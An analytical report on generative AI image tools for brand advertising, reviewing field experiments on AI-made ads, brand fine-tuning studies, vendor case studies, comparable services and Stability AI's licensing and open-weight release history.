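In *The Impact of Generative AI on Advertising Effectiveness*, Lee, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) distinguished AI-created advertisements from human-made advertisements modified by AI. In existing data and laboratory experiments, the AI-created advertisements outperformed those made by human experts, but the AI-modified ones did not.

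The team then ran a field test on the Google Display Network, which places banners on websites and in apps. NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox* reports that wholly AI-made advertisements received up to 19% more clicks than experts' work, while the modified ones showed no significant gain. The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent* reports that some of the modified advertisements did worse than the originals.

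Dataiads, an advertising technology vendor, reports a sample of 105,999 impressions and 4,026 clicks across ten conditions, all for cosmetics and beauty brands. If the clicks were spread evenly, each condition had about 400, and a measured gain of 19% would be compatible with a true gain of anywhere from about 4% to 37%. The words "up to" suggest that 19% was the best of several results, and such a result is usually partly luck. One of the researchers, Anindya Ghose, is a senior consultant at Compass Lexecon, the economics consultancy behind *The Impact of Visual Generative AI on Advertising Effectiveness* (2025).

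When AI replaced a background or a face, people found the result less realistic and were less inclined to buy. The researchers think this happens because modifying an existing image restricts the model. A model that generates the whole image can set the composition, colours and perspective together.

This finding is hard to apply to brand work, because some of the new advertisements also changed the product's design, and the best results came from AI-made advertisements for products in AI-designed packaging. The flask company can't use a picture that attracts clicks by showing a nicer flask than the one it sells. If it keeps its product photograph and has Brand Studio replace the background, it is doing something close to the modification that brought no gain. A picture from a Brand ID model is somewhere between the two conditions, since the model creates the whole scene but has to keep the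 flask unchanged. The first version of this research dates from 2024, and editing models have improved a good deal since then, so modified pictures may now look more realistic.

*Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) compared advertisements made by pairs of people with those made by one person working with an AI agent. In a 20-day test on the social network X, with 4.9 million impressions and 7,546 clicks, the study found no overall difference in click-through rate, cost per click or viewing time.

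| Live test | What it compared with human work | Difference in click-through rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hartmann and colleagues, Meta | One picture from each of seven models | From 51% higher to 23% lower; almost none on average |
| Exner and colleagues, Taboola | AI pictures within the same campaign | Not significant |
| NYU Stern, Google | Wholly AI-made advertisements | Up to 19% higher |
| NYU Stern, Google | Human advertisements modified by AI | Not significant |
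| INFORMS, Instagram | AI pictures selected for clicks and brand fit | 51% higher; 4% higher after 18 months |
| *Collaborating with AI Agents*, X | Work by a person and an AI agent | No overall difference |

### What training on a brand adds

The live tests above did not isolate the effect of training a model on a brand. The closest experiment is a set of surveys in *Automated Alignment*, by Jansen, Heitmann and colleagues (2024). They used DreamBooth to fine-tune Stable Diffusion on product shots of the electric Polestar 3, car advertisements that a survey panel had rated highly and, in the later surveys, Flickr photographs tagged with a trait such as "ruggedness" or "luxury".

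In the first survey, 571 people with driving licences rated the results from 1 to 7. The generated pictures scored 4.68 for standing out, compared with 3.43 for Polestar's real advertisements. For willingness to buy, the scores were 4.15 and 3.66, a difference that could be due to chance.

A second survey, of 101 people, compared the trained model with ordinary Stable Diffusion. The researchers used software to describe the best-rated real advertisements, then gave the descriptions to the untrained model as prompts. The trained model's pictures scored 4.73 for standing out, compared with 4.30 for the untrained model's, and 4.54 for willingness to buy, compared with 3.33. This is weaker evidence for training than it looks, because the untrained model had no pictures of the Polestar 3. The two sets probably showed different cars, and some people may have preferred one car to the other. The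 untrained model also had no reference images and no skilled person to write its prompts.

Training an image model on a trait could make people see more of that trait in its pictures. In the third survey, of 267 people, pictures from a model trained on "ruggedness" scored 4.90 for ruggedness, compared with 3.53 without that training. Training on "luxury" raised the luxury score from 5.00 to 5.43. A model trained on both traits scored lower on each than a model trained on that trait alone. None of these models' pictures made people significantly more willing to buy than Polestar's real advertisements did.

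The flask company might learn more from the fourth survey, which used Nio, a Chinese car brand that participants were unlikely to know. Training on a trait still raised the scores slightly, from 3.82 to 4.25 for ruggedness and from 5.03 to 5.19 for luxury, but neither increase was significant by the usual standard. The researchers concluded that a new brand may need longer and repeated exposure to build an image. *Picture perfect* (Heitmann, Jansen and colleagues, 2026), the published version, concluded that trained models can match and even exceed conventional advertising on such ratings.

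Participants in these surveys judged whether a picture looked rugged or luxurious, but not whether it looked like Polestar's own work. Much of the training material came from other car makers and from Flickr. The results show that training can steer how people perceive an advertisement, which is a weaker claim than Stability AI's promise that outputs will follow a brand's guidelines.

A model may need less training for a famous brand than for a small flask maker. When Hartmann and colleagues asked ordinary models for pictures of Red Bull, the models closely matched the can's shape and the brand's colours, evidently because their training data included many examples.

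### When viewers suspect or know that AI made the picture

Exner and colleagues found a large difference, not visible in the average, between AI pictures that looked artificial and those that did not. They showed each of the 1,751 pictures in their matched groups to five people and asked whether a human or AI had made it. Participants judged about a quarter of the human-made pictures to be likely or definitely AI-generated, and recognised only 41% of the AI ones.

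AI-made pictures that raters judged definitely human-made received about a third more clicks than human-made pictures with the same rating. The advantage shrank as the pictures looked more artificial, and the researchers estimate that it disappeared just past the point where raters answered "not sure". The advertisements carried no AI label, so viewers were responding to the pictures themselves. The researchers adjusted for many visual features, but artificial-looking pictures may also be worse in ways that these features don't capture.

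Strong colours and warm tones made people suspect AI, while faces and an attractive overall look made them less suspicious. Stability AI's team used a filter to mute the colours in its Stable Socks pictures, which might have made them look less artificial. But a brand with a bright palette can't do this without going off-brand.

Newer models have not removed the problem. Exner and colleagues remade 48 of the pictures with Stable Diffusion 3.5, one of the models in Brand Studio. On a scale from 0 (definitely human-made) to 1 (definitely AI), the new pictures ranged from 0.28 to 0.76 and averaged close to the middle. *AI in disguise* (Netzer, Hartmann and colleagues, 2026), a slide presentation of the same research, still reported wide variation among newer models.

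*LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) tested advertisements written by language models, so its results are weaker evidence about images. People preferred the AI version 59.1% of the time. That preference fell by 21.2 percentage points when they correctly identified the AI version, but 29.4% of participants chose it even though they knew AI had written it.

An explicit label had a larger effect in the Google test. The Decoder reported that advertisements with an AI label received about 31.5% fewer clicks than unlabelled human-made ones. If the labelled pictures were those that earned 19% more clicks without a label, the label reduced their clicks by about 42%. People also rated identical pictures lower when they knew AI had made them, so the difference can't be entirely due to worse pictures.

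Hartmann and colleagues found a much weaker reaction to a small "Imagined with AI" watermark. Leaving it visible lowered realism ratings only slightly, and the difference might have been due to chance. The watermark was easy to overlook, and people can find a picture realistic but still prefer not to click on it. Neither result shows whether months of labelled advertisements reduce people's trust in a company.

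From August 2026, the EU's AI Act is due to require advertisers to disclose AI-made or AI-altered images that could pass for real people, objects or places. A New York law in force since June 2026 requires a conspicuous notice in advertisements that show realistic AI-made people. A picture of the flask alone would not need the New York notice but might need the EU disclosure.

### Whether consistency pays, and whether brands grow alike

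None of these experiments varied visual consistency on its own. A direct test would show one group four advertisements with the same flask and another group four with slightly different flasks, all equally attractive. A week later, the researchers would ask both groups which company the pictures came from, or compare sales in the places where each set ran. Without such a test, there is little basis for saying how much a customer gains when a model keeps a brand color exactly right.

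There is some indirect theoretical support for visual consistency. Jansen and colleagues cite research suggesting that people find familiar pictures easier to take in and therefore tend to like them more, so a brand might benefit from repeating its colours and lighting. But this doesn't establish how exact the repetition has to be, and a viewer might not notice a stopper that changes from cork to steel. The press release on the Instagram campaign praises the "consistency" of the AI pictures, but the word refers to less variation in their click-through rates, not to how alike they looked.

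The same theory gives a reason to worry about sameness. Jansen and colleagues found that people considered the generated car advertisements easier to take in than real ones. They suggest that image models are good at averaging and that people find averages pleasant. If so, a generated advertisement may do well in a survey because it looks like a typical car advertisement, which doesn't help people remember the brand. The researchers warned that brands could become interchangeable if competitors trained similar tools on the same goals.

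Suppliers of brand-specific models can reasonably reply that if the flask company and its rival each train a model on their own photographs, the two models should produce different pictures. The Polestar surveys offer some support. Pictures from the model trained on luxury scored 5.43 for looking luxurious, and those from the model trained on ruggedness scored 3.72, although both models started from the same Stable Diffusion. But both models were for one brand, and a rival could also choose luxury.

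Nobody appears to have tested this reply directly. Researchers could train models for several competing brands, remove the names and logos from the pictures, and see whether people can match each picture to its brand. They would need to run the same test on the brands' earlier, human-made advertisements, which may not have been very distinctive either. In 2024 Hartmann and colleagues suggested related research on whether models can learn a company's visual essence and how AI will affect the creativity of advertising over time.

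### Why the results disagree

Some of the disagreement arises because researchers measured different things. Someone may click on a picture because it is odd, then leave without buying. In the third Polestar survey, the generated pictures scored higher than the real advertisements on attention but not on willingness to buy. A favourable opinion of a brand can take years to build, and no study here followed the same viewers for even a few months. The test 18 months after the first Instagram campaign measured clicks again, not people's opinion of the company.

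Platforms also influence who sees each picture. Their software may show one advertisement more often to people who click on everything, which would raise its click rate regardless of the picture. Hartmann and colleagues used Meta's built-in testing tool and set it to optimize for traffic, in the hope of limiting this effect. On Taboola, AI pictures received roughly a quarter fewer impressions a day than human-made ones, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. Exner and colleagues treated the two groups as equal on this measure. They argued that advertisers care about the combined effect of picture and targeting anyway, which is true for someone buying space on Taboola but makes the result harder to apply elsewhere.

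The human-made images used for comparison varied just as much. They included a $9 stock photograph, a freelancer's single attempt, a professional designer's work and a car maker's finished campaign, so a model that beats one may lose to another. None of the experiments tested AI images against the work of an agency with its normal budget and several rounds of revision.

The experiments also used old models. Taboola's pictures came from Stable Diffusion 2, and the Meta test used DALL-E 3 and other models from 2023 and early 2024. Current models draw lettering and products much more accurately, which should remove some of the errors that made AI pictures easy to recognize. Viewers now see far more AI pictures than they did in 2023, so they may have become better at spotting them or stopped caring whether a picture is AI-made.

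## Customer reports and comparable services

Customers could answer questions that experiments leave open, such as how many generated pictures a marketing team publishes and how long its designers spend correcting them. There is very little evidence of this kind for Brand Studio. Stability AI named one early partner at the launch, the digital marketing agency Huge, which was still the only customer quoted on the product page in July 2026.

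In a statement that 4o4-ai reprinted in full, Huge's chief creative officer, Ez Blaine, complained that most AI tools are "built for speed, not craft" and said the people at Stability AI think like makers. Blaine also called them flexible partners, willing to "go deep into the code and build something custom".

Most of this praises Stability AI as a supplier rather than Brand Studio as a product. It suggests that Stability AI will write custom software for a partner, which someone on the $50 plan shouldn't expect. As 4o4-ai pointed out, Stability AI did not say which brands Huge used Brand Studio for or how much work was involved. Blaine also did not mention training a Brand ID model, so the statement is not evidence that such a model works.

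### HubSpot and Mercado Libre

In October 2025, Stability AI's *Customer Stories* listed three customers: HubSpot, Mercado Libre and Stride. All three stories predate Brand Studio by at least six months. HubSpot and Mercado Libre used Stable Diffusion for marketing images, while Stride, an education company, built a reading app.

HubSpot sells marketing and sales software to nearly 260,000 businesses. It offered them an image generator that ran on Stable Diffusion through Amazon Bedrock, a service for renting AI models. AWS's *HubSpot Scales Image Generation 150% with Stability AI in Amazon Bedrock* reports that HubSpot's customers made 300,000 images within four months, "a 150 percent increase above the initial monthly cap of 120,000 images".

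The 150% figure compares a four-month total with a one-month limit. The average was 75,000 images a month, well below the limit, and the total comes to little more than one image per HubSpot customer. AWS also says that customers no longer spend hours searching stock photo libraries or weeks waiting for a shoot, but it gives no figures for the time or money saved.

AWS calls the images "on-brand", but its example is a drone shot of a mountain valley for a blog post, and it doesn't mention training a model on any customer's brand. HubSpot's product manager, Sean Carroll, likes getting new models automatically, as when version 3.5 replaced Stable Diffusion 3 Large. That is convenient for blog pictures but might not suit a brand in the middle of a campaign, because the same prompt could produce a different look.

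The situation of Mercado Libre, Latin America's largest online marketplace, is closer to the flask company's. Its GenAds system makes display advertisements for sellers, most of them small or medium-sized businesses. Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet writes a prompt to suit the product, and Stable Diffusion generates a background such as a beach. The system then combines the background with the product. According to Stability AI's *Mercado Libre Achieves 25% Growth in Ad Click-through Rate*, GenAds has made more than 90,000 advertisements in seven countries. Stability AI claims a click-through rate 25% higher than that of "traditional ads" and 45% more impressions.

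Stability AI doesn't say who measured this or how. If sellers chose which products to advertise through GenAds, those products may have attracted more clicks anyway. Better placement could also have helped. Mutt Data, the contractor that built GenAds, also built a bidding system for Mercado Libre's product advertisements, and *Mercado Libre achieves 25% more ad clicks with Muttdata* credits that system with a 25% gain in clicks. Without a description of the test, outsiders can't separate the effect of the pictures from that of the bidding, though the two projects may have covered different advertisements and the matching figures may be a coincidence.

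The claimed gain could be consistent with the Google experiment, in which AI modifications of human-made advertisements did not significantly increase clicks. That experiment started with experts' work, whereas a small seller may start with an image of a product on a plain white background, which leaves more room for improvement.

### Why success stories are a poor guide to typical results

A single honest case report is enough to prove that a use is feasible. The Mercado Libre case shows that a company can put generated backgrounds behind tens of thousands of products and run the results as advertisements.

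Customers can't judge what to expect from a vendor's published customer stories, because the vendor picks which customers to write about. Suppose 20 companies try a tool that has no effect on clicks, and each measures the change with a random error of about 15% (one standard deviation). On average, the luckiest of the 20 will see a gain of about 28%, which the vendor could truthfully publish. The same kind of selection probably explains part of the lead of the best AI picture in Hartmann and colleagues' Meta test.

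Failures are rarely written up, because a company that cancels has little reason to help the vendor write about it, and the vendor has no reason to ask. None of the customer stories from Stability AI, Adobe, AWS or Amazon discussed here describes a customer that gave up, so they can't be used to estimate how many did.

### Other services that train on a brand's pictures

Several companies sell the same basic service as Brand ID, and some disclose more about what it requires. The entries below come from Stability AI's September 2026 price list, a November 2026 Adobe FAQ, a December 2026 copy of Ideogram's *Train a custom AI image model on your brand* and a November 2025 copy of WPP's *Image Training in Creative Studio*. The entries for Firefly Foundry come from an announcement by Adobe (2025).

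| | Brand Studio (Sept 2026) | Firefly Custom Models (Nov 2026) | Firefly Foundry (Oct 2025) | Ideogram (Dec 2026) | WPP Creative Studio (Nov 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images required | Not stated | 10–30 | The client's whole catalogue | 15–100; more for Enterprise | 5–30 |
| Who trains | Customer or Stability AI | Customer | Adobe, with the client | Customer; Ideogram helps Enterprise clients | User |
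| Price | By quotation | 500 credits per model, 20 per picture | Not stated | $40 per training run, plus a charge per picture | Not stated |
| Outside models | Yes, including Nano Banana and Seedream | Yes, elsewhere in Firefly | Not stated | None listed | Not stated |
| Where the model runs | Stability AI's platform; self-hosting on offer, but not stated for Brand ID | Adobe's servers | Not stated | Ideogram's servers | WPP's platform |
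| Can the customer take it away? | Not stated | No | Not stated | No download offered | Not stated; tied to one project |

The cheapest services cost little enough to try. The Stable Socks model needed seven training runs, which would cost $280 at Ideogram. Adobe doesn't let customers retrain a finished model, so each correction requires a new one, and seven models would use 3,500 credits. These figures exclude staff time. WPP lets users make up to 20 versions of each model and test five at a time, so it evidently doesn't expect the first version to be the best.

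WPP, an investor in Stability AI, announced that it would build Stability AI's models into its own operating system, WPP Open. But WPP's instructions for image training do not name the underlying model, so the feature may or may not use Stable Diffusion. Nor is the feature evidence that WPP's agencies use Brand Studio. Each trained model works only within the project where the user created it, so a team that starts another project for the same brand would presumably have to train again.

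Ideogram describes its custom model as "like a hosted LoRA". Customers train it on Ideogram 3.0, although the company has since released the weights of Ideogram 4. Ideogram's privacy policy lists training the company's own models as one use of pictures uploaded on the Pro and Team plans, while Enterprise uploads do not go into its shared models. Adobe says it never trains its general models on a customer's uploads. A company with an unreleased product has reason to check these terms before comparing prices.

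Firefly Foundry resembles the expensive end of Brand Studio, where Stability AI's researchers do the training. Adobe works directly with the client and can cover video, audio, vector graphics and 3D as well as images. The announcement lists companies including Coca-Cola and PepsiCo as users of Firefly and Adobe's marketing software, GenStudio, but not specifically of Foundry.

The same announcement introduced Firefly Design Intelligence, which Adobe developed after working with Coca-Cola. It turns a brand's design rules into "StyleIDs" that Adobe's programs use to choose and arrange the parts of a layout. This is a different way to keep a brand consistent. An image model doesn't have to draw a logo if a program places the finished file according to a rule.

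Firefly also has an agent similar to Brand Studio's combination of Producer Mode and Curated Model Routing. It carries out a user's request with Adobe's tools and other companies' models, according to The Agile Brand Guide's *Adobe Firefly Expands as the AI Creative Studio* (2026).

### What users of these services report

Adobe has published far more customer stories than Stability AI. In March 2025, Adobe (2025) listed ten businesses and agencies that used Firefly, about half of them with custom models:

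- Studio Rx, an agency in the IPG Health network, created a character called Rxie and a new brand identity in weeks. Adobe says this would traditionally have taken months.
- Tapestry, which owns the handbag brand Coach, makes digital replicas of Coach bags for focus groups, social media and shop displays.
- Accenture trained models on its own design style and uses them to adapt content for 19 industries.
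- The agency Monks made 270 versions of a banner in one day, but with Firefly inside Photoshop. Adobe doesn't mention a custom model for this job.

Studio Rx was an easy test of accuracy because the pictures had no existing product to match. The agency was advertising itself, and Adobe (2024) says Firefly helped to invent the characters. The Coach bags are a much harder test, since they have stitching, clasps and a logo that customers know well. Adobe says the replicas are in demand within the company but doesn't report how many a designer had to correct, which the flask company would want to know.

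Adobe also cites a study by the research firm Forrester, which found that Firefly let companies produce 70 to 80% more variants of their marketing material and cut the time spent reviewing and fixing it by up to 75% over three years. The study is one of Forrester's "Total Economic Impact" studies, which vendors commission. The figures cover Firefly as a whole, so they don't show what training on a brand adds.

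Bria also offers brand training. AWS reports that Eurostampa, a packaging company, used Bria's platform to make 9,000 different Nutella labels in days instead of weeks, with "100 percent brand compliance". That figure depends on what counts as compliance. If a designer places the real logo over a generated pattern, every label will have a correct logo, whether or not the model could have drawn it. The figure would then not measure the model's ability to reproduce a logo, though this hardly matters to a company that needs labels.

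Ideogram mentions a footwear brand that trained a separate model for each of its product divisions. This fits Stability AI's advice that most customers need several models.

General tools have success stories too. Amazon Ads' *Hisense Mexico and EPA increase return on ad spend by 48%* describes how the electronics company Hisense and its agency, EPA, used Amazon's image generator to make advertisements for Mexican shoppers. Amazon reports a higher click-through rate ("+50", presumably a percentage), a 48% higher return on ad spend and a 32% lower advertising cost of sales. The last two are the same result, because return on ad spend is sales divided by advertising costs and advertising cost of sales is its inverse (1/1.48 ≈ 0.68).

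The earlier advertisements were global and had little appeal in Mexico, so local photographs might have done just as well. Still, Amazon claims gains for a general tool that are as large as any Stability AI reports, so large gains in a customer story are not by themselves a reason to pay for brand training.

### The case for a managed brand platform

In *Marketing's upper middle embraces AI creative production*, Bradley (2026) reported in October that large-scale AI production is becoming common even among marketing chiefs outside the biggest advertisers. Many companies are therefore choosing between kinds of AI tool.

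Stability AI argues for a managed platform on the grounds that chat tools don't suit large-scale production. In its AWS listing for Brand Style, the company promised repeatable workflows, fewer location shoots and less retouching. The customer also gets an interface built around its brand. When the product was still called Dream Studio, Stability AI described it as "your brand's version of Dream Studio", with presets for particular looks and audiences. A junior marketer can pick a preset without knowing how to prompt for effects such as soft side light.

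This matters most in a large organisation, where dozens of people in several countries make pictures and few of them are designers. Colleagues can comment on and approve pictures inside Brand Studio, and the Enterprise offer adds access controls, support and apparently indemnity. A company could assemble all this from separate products, but someone would have to maintain the combination.

Whether the training itself pays depends mainly on how often the company will use the model. If setting it up costs F minutes of staff time, and each usable picture takes g minutes with a general model and t minutes with the trained one, the company breaks even after

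n = F / (g − t)

pictures. Suppose the flask company spends 60 hours (3,600 minutes) on choosing pictures, writing captions and reviewing versions. If a usable picture then takes 25 minutes instead of 40, the company breaks even after 240 pictures. If the trained model saves only five minutes per picture, it takes 720. Fees for the platform push the number up further. The count also starts again, at least partly, when the company changes the flask or the vendor changes the base model.

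Stability AI has not published g or t for any customer. A useful case study of Brand Studio would include both figures.

### The case for a general model or self-hosting

Reference images avoid the initial set-up. If the stopper changes, the flask company attaches a new photograph. The best general models did well enough in Alibaba's tests on shop pictures to make reference images a serious option for products.

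Ideogram sells custom models, supports reference images and licenses its weights, so its advice on choosing among them is somewhat less one-sided than most. It recommends reference images for a single picture or edit that should follow an existing image, and a custom model for a style, subject or product that the customer will reuse across many prompts. The break-even calculation supports the same advice.

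Self-hosting an open-weight model also keeps the brand's files on its own machines and prevents the supplier from withdrawing or changing the model. The company keeps the trained weights, which none of the hosted services in the table clearly allows. But it needs engineers and graphics cards, and has to build or buy editing and approval tools. The licence may also restrict commercial use. Ideogram permits fine-tuning of its public weights for non-commercial use and charges for commercial self-hosting based on the monthly number of images, so a flask company that trained the weights for its advertising would need Ideogram's agreement. Bria offers a middle way by letting customers take its weights and fine-tune them.

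Being able to keep the model matters more when the supplier's plans are uncertain. In October, 24matins' *Stability AI se relance dans la musique avec Sean Parker aux manettes* (2026) described Stability AI as turning to music, with three new audio models and a music-editing program. This doesn't mean the company will close Brand Studio, but if it did, a department that had spent months on Brand ID models and Campaigns would lose much of that work unless its contract let it take the weights.

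### Testing before signing

The flask company can test brand training on its own product instead of relying on other companies' reports. Brand Studio's free trial excludes Brand ID, but a training run at Ideogram costs $40. That would show how well brand training can handle the company's flask, though not how well Stability AI does it. To test Stability AI's version, the company would have to negotiate a paid pilot.

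A fair pilot would give the same prompts to the trained model and to a good general model with reference images. Staff who know the flask would accept or reject each picture without being told which model made it, and someone would record the time spent on corrections. Unless a skilled person writes the general model's prompts, the test will be biased toward the trained model.

The number of pictures also matters. If staff accept 75 of 100 pictures from the trained model and 60 of 100 from the general one, the true difference could plausibly be from about 2 to 28 percentage points. With the same percentages but only 20 pictures from each, the trained model could plausibly be worse. Half a dozen good pictures in a vendor's demonstration are therefore too few to justify a contract.

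## Licences, releases and funding: how far Stability AI has left open source

A company that trains a model of its brand with Stability AI also depends on what Stability AI does next. When Brand Studio launched, The Decoder described Stability AI as turning from open source to commercial products, and Hiller described a pivot towards enterprise revenue. Such descriptions can refer to Stability AI's licence, whether it publishes weights, or its sources of income, which changed at different times. Stability AI tightened its licence in 2023 and relaxed it in 2024. It published its last new image model in October 2024, and it has run a hosted service since 2022.

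### What each licence allowed

CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, the 2022 licence for Stable Diffusion, let anyone from a hobbyist to a multinational run the model, fine-tune it and sell the results without paying. Its restrictions concern how people use the model and would hardly affect a company that sells household goods. Among other things, the licence forbids exploiting minors, harassing people, spreading falsehoods to harm someone and giving medical advice.

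Terms.law's licence comparison, *What Stable Diffusion's Terms Actually Say*, shows no revenue limit for two older models, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL. A large advertiser can therefore still use both commercially for free, if it can accept worse lettering than later models produce.

In December 2023, seven months after it open-sourced the Dream Studio interface, Stability AI was charging for commercial use of newer models. Its non-commercial licence from that month, held in ScanCode LicenseDB, required anyone who wanted to use a model commercially or offer it through a hosted service to contact the company. Hobbyists and researchers still paid nothing. Small firms could buy a Professional membership for $20 a month, according to Terms.law, and large ones needed an Enterprise licence. This was the biggest step away from the 2022 terms, and it came more than two years before Brand Studio.

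The paid terms caused a dispute in June 2024, when Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. In its *License Update*, the company conceded that the model's commercial licence had caused "some confusion and concern" and that the model had quality problems, mainly with body poses. The company replaced the licence within weeks. Digital Trends reported that the new terms expanded the free tier and removed the limits on how many images people could generate.

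The replacement is the Community License, which still governs the company's current models. The full text, dated 5 July 2024, is in ScanCode LicenseDB's *Stability AI Community License Agreement 2024* (2024). Commercial use is free for anyone with annual revenue of up to $1 million.

Suppose the flask company has sales of $600,000 a year. It can run Stable Diffusion 3.5 on its own computer, train a LoRA on photographs of the flask and use the resulting pictures in advertisements, all without paying. It has to register with Stability AI first, because advertising is a commercial purpose. The company owns the LoRA, but if it shares the LoRA or offers a service that uses the model, it must pass on the licence and display the words "Powered by Stability AI".

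The free licence ends immediately when the company's sales pass $1 million, counting all revenue, including that of parent and sister companies, whether or not the model helped to earn it. The company then has to ask for an Enterprise licence, which Stability AI may grant "in its sole discretion". When the agreement terminates, users must delete the models and any derivative works, including LoRAs. In *License Update*, Stability AI promised never to ask people to delete their fine-tunes, but only while the licence applies to them. A growing firm could therefore lose its flask model unless it arranges an Enterprise licence in time.

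Stability AI says on its *Select a license* page that declining a new enterprise customer would not fit its goal of making the models widely available, so a refusal seems unlikely in practice. It also says research is free at any level of revenue. The licence text counts evaluation and testing as non-commercial, so a large firm can probably try the model on its own products before it pays. Any use in the business, even internal use, requires the Enterprise licence. Stability AI offers custom model training as an extra, which suggests that a large customer can buy a model trained on its brand and run it outside Brand Studio.

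| Terms | Hobbyist | Small firm | Large firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| CreativeML OpenRAIL-M (2022) | Free | Free, including commercial use | Free, including commercial use |
| Non-commercial licence and paid membership (December 2023) | Free | $20 a month for commercial use | Enterprise licence for commercial use |
| Community License (July 2024) | Free | Free up to $1 million in revenue | Free for research; Enterprise licence for commercial use |

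The Community License also bars users from building their own foundation model with Stability AI's models or the images they generate, although the company says LoRAs and other fine-tunes do not count. A user who sues Stability AI, claiming that its models or their output infringe the user's intellectual property, loses the licence on the day of filing and must stop using the models.

Stability AI presented the new terms as a return to its "core open source principles". A user of Hugging Face, the website where the company posts its model weights, objected in *Incorrect statement on website related to Stability AI Community License* that a cap on commercial use breaks those principles. The user suggested dual licensing, which means offering the same software under a free licence and a separate commercial one. The objection is correct under the strict definition of open source, and ScanCode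 LicenseDB lists the licence as "Proprietary Free".

Besides lacking an open source licence, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large would be hard for outsiders to rebuild, although they can use and adapt it. The European Open Source AI Index's *Stable Diffusion*, part of a research project that rates how open AI systems are, assessed the model in September 2025. The weights were available to anyone who gave contact details and accepted the licence, and a scientific paper described the method. But the index found no training code or hardware information, and called the company's language about its training data unclear.

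Stability AI's licensing moved away from open source in 2023 and partly back towards it in 2024, when small firms, but not large ones, regained free commercial use. The revenue threshold for free use was still $1 million in November 2026, seven months after Brand Studio's launch.

### Which models people can download

Stability AI could change its licence at any time, so the table below lists its releases to show what it has been willing to give away. The table draws on the company's list of announcements, its *Core Models* (2025), which lists the models its licences cover, and reports about Stable Audio 3.0. It leaves out video models and updates to existing models.

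| Models | Type | Released | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | Image | June 2024 | Published |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Large, Stable Image Core, Stable Image Ultra | Image | 2024 | Not published; hosted services only |
| Stable Fast 3D | 3D | 2024 | Published |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Large and Large Turbo | Image | October 2024 | Published |
| Stable Point Aware 3D | 3D | By January 2025 | Published |
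| Stable Audio Open Small | Audio | 2025 | Published |
| Stable Audio 3.0 Small, Small SFX and Medium | Audio | May 2026 | Published |
| Stable Audio 3.0 Large | Audio | May 2026 | Not published; API and enterprise customers only |

Stability AI has not released a new open-weight image model since Stable Diffusion 3.5. It has released add-ons for that model called ControlNets, which let a user guide the composition with an outline or a depth map, and versions that run faster on Nvidia and AMD hardware. In late November 2026, Stable Diffusion 3.5 was still the newest image model on the company's licence page. The page had been updated that year, since it also listed Stable Audio 3.0, which Stability AI added on 21 May 2026, a day after its launch, according to ConductAtlas. Stability AI's own pages list no "Stable Diffusion 4", though a few low-quality websites have run stories about one.

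Stability AI released the first Stable Diffusion in August 2022 and version 3.5 in October 2024, 26 months later. It published no successor in the following 25 months. In June 2026 Krea, which makes creative software, released the weights of two versions of its image model under a licence that *Krea 2 Technical Report* (Lee, 2026) calls permissive. Ideogram published the weights of its new model the same month but charges for commercial use. The Decoder's *Ideogram 4.0 drops as an open-weight model with native 2K resolution* reported that Ideogram's model ranked first among open-weight models on DesignArena, a public leaderboard. A flask company that wants to run a current image model on its own machines would now probably start with a competitor's.

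Stability AI has been more generous with audio. Music Business Worldwide's *Stability AI launches new audio models that can generate 6-minute music tracks* dates Stable Audio 3.0 to 20 May 2026, six weeks after Brand Studio. People can download three of the four models. According to The Decoder's *Stability AI launches Stable Audio 3.0 with up to six-minute tracks*, the company keeps the largest for API users and enterprise customers. Stability AI's *Stable Audio 3.0* page recommends that model for professional sound production.

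Holding back its biggest model makes Stability AI less open than it was in October 2024, when it published Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, which has 8.1 billion parameters. *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion 3.5 Text-to-Image Generation Model* (Waters, 2024) described Large as the most powerful model in its family. Even then, the company kept some finished products to itself. It built Stable Image Ultra, a hosted model for advertising and product pictures, on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large (Stability AI, *Stable Image Ultra*, 2024). Anyone could download the base model, but not the version tuned for the customers Brand Studio would later target.

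Stability AI has not explained the long gap in image models. Brand Studio may be part of the reason, since Stability AI has less need to pay for training a new Stable Diffusion when it can send customers' requests to Nano Banana or Seedream. The training data may matter too. Stability AI trained Stable Audio 3.0 entirely on licensed material, whereas Stable Diffusion traces back to LAION-5B, a collection of billions of captioned web images, according to the European index. Stability AI still faces lawsuits over its image models and can't take back a model once it is published, so it has reason to hesitate before releasing another.

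### What the launch of Brand Studio changed

Brand Studio is a closed product. Stability AI calls it "fully managed", meaning that the company handles updates and maintenance. The company has apparently released no counterpart to StableStudio, the open-source copy of Dream Studio's interface. Two of the outside models in Brand Studio are also closed, and the brand features are only for enterprise customers. The product has little of the openness Stability AI was known for in 2022, when it let anyone download the whole model.

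Sacra, which publishes research for investors, also describes a transition from open-source releases to paid, filtered services. But in the same profile, it calls Stability AI an open-source company that releases weights under permissive licences. Sacra uses "open source" loosely in both descriptions, and a licence that requires larger businesses to pay is not permissive in the usual sense.

But the change began before the launch, as the closed website, the paid licences and the private models for large customers all came earlier. In 2024 the computer maker Lenovo got an exclusive fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion for an image program on its devices. The same year Akkaraju hired Hanno Basse, an entertainment industry veteran, as chief technology officer, and the film director James Cameron joined the board. Stability AI had been turning to professional customers for about two years when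 it renamed Dream Studio.

After Brand Studio launched, people could still download the Stable Diffusion 3.5 weights on the same terms as before. In September 2026 Stability AI offered self-hosting on Brand Studio's price list, and in December its home page still had a menu entry for a self-hosting licence.

In 2024, Akkaraju promised to keep releasing cutting-edge open models, and he has partly kept that promise. Stable Diffusion 3.5 came four months later, and the audio models are recent. The promise looks increasingly weak for images, because a model from 2024 is no longer cutting-edge.

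The claim in the press is therefore roughly right about images but wrong about timing. Stability AI has stopped publishing new image models, at least for now, without announcing that it would. It still publishes the weights of new audio models, and its older image models remain available. It is fair to call the company less open with images than it was in 2024, but saying it has "left open source" implies that it was open source to begin with and that it has stopped publishing altogether.

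### Revenue and the weights

Income is the weakest test of openness, because a company can earn money from weights that it publishes. Stability AI does this by requiring small firms that build their work around Stable Diffusion to become paying customers once they grow past the $1 million revenue threshold. Free downloads also help create demand for hosted versions, since many people who try a model at home would rather not run it themselves at work.

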